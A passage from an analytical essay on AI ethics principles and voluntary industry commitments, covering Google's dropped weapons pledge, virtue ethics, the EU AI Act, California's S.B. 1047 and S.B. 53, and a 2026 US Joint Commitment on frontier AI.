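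The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, with scores ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent. The companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their detailed results, because they give the software company Palantir a zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed table.

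These scores measure public disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. Publishing security details may also help attackers. Other scores are too generous. The commitment on labelling audio and images scored highest, at 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such content received the points automatically. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but such reports also help advertise the models. The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. Two researchers scored every item separately and at first agreed on 76 percent of them, since it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children".

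The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the company signed the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish progress reports, partly to show whether a commitment changed their behaviour. Until companies do so, Hagendorff's claim that promises have little effect is possible but unproven. For nearly half of the items, though, outsiders who searched hundreds of documents could not confirm that a company had done what it promised.

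### Google's weapons pledge

Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens of Google employees resigned in May 2018 over Project Maven, a contract involving drone footage. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and, days later according to AP, published its principles on 7 June. It called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

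Hagendorff treats the withdrawal from Maven as a partial exception to the rule that financial interests determine what companies do, but adds that Google may have been protecting its reputation. Google announced the withdrawal before publishing its AI principles, so they did not cause it. The principles' pledge covered technologies whose "principal purpose" is to injure people or directly help others do so. It might not have ruled Maven out, because a company could argue that software for analysing drone footage has a different purpose.

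On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 text. Its *Responsible AI* statement announced three new tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It said that AI had become as pervasive as mobile phones and that democracies should win the competition between countries for leadership in AI. It did not mention that the weapons pledge was gone, which SiliconANGLE (2025) and other outlets pointed out. The new text promises "appropriate human oversight" and an assessment of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. In 2018 Google had applied such a test to harmful technologies in general but had excluded weapons outright. The expert group in Brussels had made much the same change when it dropped its red lines.

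Google then agreed in April 2026 to supply AI for classified military work. The US War Department, formerly the Defense Department, named it among eight companies whose systems it would put to "lawful operational use". *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (王, 2026) relays BBC reporting that the contract allows any lawful government purpose but bars domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google told the BBC that its reviews of such contracts include compliance with its AI principles. Compliance is easier now that the principles no longer exclude weapons.

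Protest did not stop the Pentagon contract this time. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 and told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that would help kill people. Another former DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. In Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a colleague who had fought the deal internally recounts that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, insisted the principles "haven't changed". Yet Google (2026) had written in its annual report that February that it had "updated" them the year before.

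The case supports Hagendorff's point that codes lack enforcement, since Google withdrew a public promise and faced no legal penalty. It gives weaker support to his view that codes make no difference, because Google removed the pledge more than a year before it signed the contract and would have had little reason to do so if the pledge had constrained nobody. But the constraint was narrow. While the pledge was in force, Google took on Project Nimbus, a contract that, according to Biddle, supplies AI tools to Israel's military and to weapons manufacturers. Google could still claim to have kept its word, because injury is not the principal purpose of general-purpose cloud services.

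### Virtue as a remedy

Hagendorff thinks most guidelines are deontological, meaning they rely on rules and duties. He wants to add virtue ethics, which focuses on character. In his view, families, universities and companies should cultivate honesty, courage, empathy and care in the people who build AI, so that they notice problems early and are prepared to refuse some tasks. He also asks ethicists to learn enough about the technology to give usable advice. He likes the proposal for a standard datasheet that records how and why a set of training data was collected. Finally, he calls for legislation, independent audits, better university courses and complaint bodies that compensate people harmed by AI.

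In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) expands on the role of character. He names four basic virtues (justice, honesty, responsibility and care) and two more, prudence and fortitude, that help people act on the basic four despite psychological pressures they may not notice. He also proposes measures organisations can use to cultivate these virtues.

Cultivating character is an odd response to Hagendorff's argument that breaking a code has no consequences and that economic incentives easily override ethical commitments. An engineer who becomes more honest still has the same employer and the same incentives. McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers at Volkswagen objected to their managers about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. A safe way to report the matter outside the company might have helped more than stronger character, and only three of the 22 guidelines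 Hagendorff compared discuss protecting whistleblowers.

Audits and complaint bodies do address the problem Hagendorff diagnoses, but he gives them a single paragraph at the end of his discussion of virtue. In the same discussion he writes that ethics must stop wanting to "limit, control, or steer", which is hard to reconcile with a call for new law. The best defence of his position is that enforcement also depends on character. An auditor needs staff who answer truthfully, and a regulator may never hear of a violation unless an employee reports it. The Maven protest also shows that employees can end a contract when enough of them act together on their convictions. But this defence makes virtue a supplement to enforcement, and Hagendorff offers no evidence that teaching virtue changes behaviour, though he had just dismissed codes for failing that test.

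Hagendorff later directed this criticism at his own field, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics* that it is very hard to find papers that question whether people should use a particular AI application at all. He took this as a sign of the field's "affirmative" foundations. That brings him closer to Ochigame, who wanted to discuss bans while the companies discussed bias. In 2020 Hagendorff had written that ethics should not "stifle activity", but anyone who seriously asks whether the police should have facial recognition has to be willing to stop them from using it.

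## Whether principles held back binding law, 2020–2026

Wagner, Ochigame and Hagendorff believed that voluntary principles hold back binding law, but in 2020 there was hardly any AI law to test this against. By December 2026 the European Union and California had passed AI laws, while the US federal government still preferred voluntary arrangements.

A critic who claims that principles held back a particular law has to show that the law was likely, that companies adopted principles partly to avert it, that the principles influenced lawmakers, and that the law was later or weaker as a result.

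A company has a financial motive to regulate itself when S < (p − q) × R, where S is the cost of self-regulation, R is what a law would cost the company, and self-regulation cuts the law's chance of passing from p to q. In a hypothetical case, a law would cost a company 100 and has a 60 percent chance of passing. Publishing principles and hiring a few ethicists costs 20 and lowers that chance to 30 percent, so the company spends 20 to save an expected 30. Principles can also pay if they only soften the law, as Ochigame suspected, without changing its chance of passing. If the law would now cost 60 instead of 100, the expected saving is 24.

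These calculations depend on the company's guesses about p and q. A company that overestimates its influence may publish principles that no lawmaker notices, so wanting to forestall a law does not mean the company succeeded.

Some evidence that voluntary commitments can hold back regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials in a series of experiments, then measured how much they still wanted the government to act. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

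The mechanism Wagner assumed can therefore work, even on officials. But the participants were reacting to descriptions, and no legislature held a vote. Officials may also trust AI principles less than promises to cut pollution, because a company's "fairness" is harder to check than a factory's emissions.

### The European Union

The EU is a useful case for examining whether principles delayed law, because its guidelines came first. The expert group published them in April 2019. That July, Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for president of the European Commission, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. The Commission instead produced a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

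When the Commission proposed the Act, it described the requirements for high-risk systems as "the result of two years of preparatory work". It had derived them from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Supporters of the guidelines can therefore trace the law back to them, while critics can ask why the Commission spent two years on preparation.

The Act's preamble lists the expert group's seven principles, describes them as non-binding and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The Act also turns several of them into duties. The maker of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must control the quality of its data, make the system accurate and secure, and let a person oversee it. However, the Act mostly leaves environmental well-being to voluntary codes.

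The Act also brought back some of the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had drawn up and the expert group had dropped.

| Proposed red line | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Bans it where the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate |
| Automated identification by facial recognition | Bans live use by police in public places, except to find missing people and certain victims, prevent attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes |
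| AI systems that conceal what they are | Requires makers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Does not cover military systems |

The guidelines probably did not cause the wide exceptions for the police. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a full ban on live facial recognition in public, but member state governments insisted on exceptions.

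Industry lobbied mainly over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had told EU officials its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default. In November 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for such models in place of binding rules. This closely fits the forestalling claim, but the proposal largely failed. The Act put binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and those duties have applied since August 2025. Companies may follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but Meta, which refused to sign it, has the same legal duties as other makers of these models.

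The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Its reasons had little to do with ethical principles. It said technical standards were not ready, and it also wanted to reduce the burden on European companies.

The Commission could have begun drafting a law in 2018 instead of asking for guidelines, so critics can plausibly blame the guidelines for a delay of a year or two. But von der Leyen promised legislation only three months after they appeared, which makes it hard to believe that they had satisfied anyone. EU legislation is slow anyway, with the General Data Protection Regulation taking more than four years from proposal to adoption and the AI Act about three. The guidelines may have saved time by giving the drafters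 a list of requirements that companies had already tried. On balance, they seem to have done more to prepare the law than to delay it.

### California

California fits the critics' account better. In 2024 its legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, S.B. 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

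S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. Several of these developers had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, so the law turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. S.B. 53 would not have covered Google's weapons pledge, which the company dropped without giving such an explanation, because the pledge was not part of a safety framework.

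However, the duty is limited. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains, and a company that sets low standards can easily meet them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for companies in the law's top tier, where revenue starts at $500 million.

California's 2025 law came later than S.B. 1047 would have and was weaker, which fits the claim that voluntary principles hold back binding law. It is less clear that the principles were the cause. Newsom's main stated objection to S.B. 1047 was that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The companies' existing practice probably mattered more in 2025, when legislators needed a bill that Newsom would sign and could base it on promises the industry had already made. Such promises make a law easier to pass but may also limit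 how much it requires.

### Washington in 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

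The withdrawal counts against the claim that voluntary principles hold back binding law, because a voluntary arrangement did not prevent government intervention for even two weeks. But companies and the public could not look up the rules, since the administration kept the framework secret. Wagner's complaint that the European Commission never said what would trigger stricter rules applies even more strongly here.

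On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and keep it from hacking other systems
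- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump called the safety agreement between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding". Duball reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

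Connor Martin used to help run the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, where agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he applied the same tests to the Joint Commitment. The signers wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin pointed out that nobody can prove such a sentence false. They used "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards and best practices. Martin's deeper objection is that the document does not change the companies' incentives, since a company will move money and computing power from making its models more capable to making them safer only if safety failures hurt it more than falling behind. He also found the text less detailed than the 2023 White House commitments.

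The companies have since answered part of this criticism. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that all six agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. Anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies promised only to "aim" for a first board committee meeting by the end of January. S.B. 1047 would have legally required roughly the same kind of auditor from the start of 2026.

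By Wagner's criteria for serious ethics, the Joint Commitment does best on outside oversight, though each company chooses its own auditor. It has no settled list of standards because the companies haven't written them yet, and it doesn't specify what happens to a company that breaks its commitments. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

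The agreement also had supporters. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start". The best argument for the agreement is its speed. Six companies agreed to have auditors in place within about three months, whereas the EU's duties for high-risk systems were not due until two years after the AI Act entered into force. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight stands behind it.

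Whether the Joint Commitment held back a law depends on how likely a law was, and one was not very likely. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But two weeks before the signing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported the same lack of agreement.

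Events around the signing look more suspicious. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Two days after the signing, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill. The agreement gave opponents of regulation an example to cite, but most of them already opposed regulation, so the agreement more likely followed from their opposition than caused it.

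By the same inequality, if a law has only a 10 percent chance of passing and would cost a company 100, an agreement that removed the risk would save it at most 10 on average. The company might still sign if the promises cost it almost nothing. This could explain the cautious wording, but so could the difficulty of getting six rivals and a president to agree on one page.

### Companies that asked for regulation

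The critique has the most trouble explaining why the heads of leading AI companies asked for regulation in 2026. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared the plans that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published over five weeks that summer. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

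The government seems to have been more reluctant than the companies to make binding rules that autumn. This fits Wagner's argument, which blamed governments as well as companies, better than it fits other critics' claim that principles were an industry plan to avoid law. It also offers a way out of Wagner's paradox, in which a conscientious company has to break voluntary guidelines to make them binding. The company can ask for a law instead, although it may not get one.

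Ochigame's account holds up better, because Ochigame expected companies to accept moderate rules and fight only serious restrictions. Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. David Siegel had once suggested something similar to Joichi Ito. Hassabis's stated reason was that AI is advancing so fast that testing has to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". The financial body is private, but brokers must belong to it, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI version would be binding regulation if it had those powers, but would otherwise look more like the Partnership on AI.

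*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to give outside evaluators access to their development work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in the same article that outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless someone also makes the companies fix the problems they find. A law that required testing but not fixes would be the kind of moderate rule that Ochigame described. Ochigame's point that large companies can comply more easily fits less well, since these plans cover only the most powerful models and most of the burden would fall on the companies proposing them.

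In the summer, Amodei proposed an agency that could block a model's release, much as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. These measures would restrict Anthropic's own main product, which is hard to reconcile with Ochigame's account.

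The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was much milder. Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

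The companies' explanation is that AI is dangerous and competition makes it hard to slow down alone. Amodei spoke of "very real risks" after the White House meeting. A company that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to one that does not, whereas a law would delay both. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. All three chief executives also preferred American leadership to a patchwork of state rules, and the patchwork would cost them more whatever they think about safety.

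Both motives may be real, but they lead to different laws. A company that mainly fears a race should accept strict limits as long as its rivals face them too, while one that mainly wants cheap, uniform rules should try to override state laws and make it hard for the government to block a model. Amodei's November plan fits the fear of a race, but the bill his company had circulated a month earlier looks more like a bid for cheap, uniform rules.
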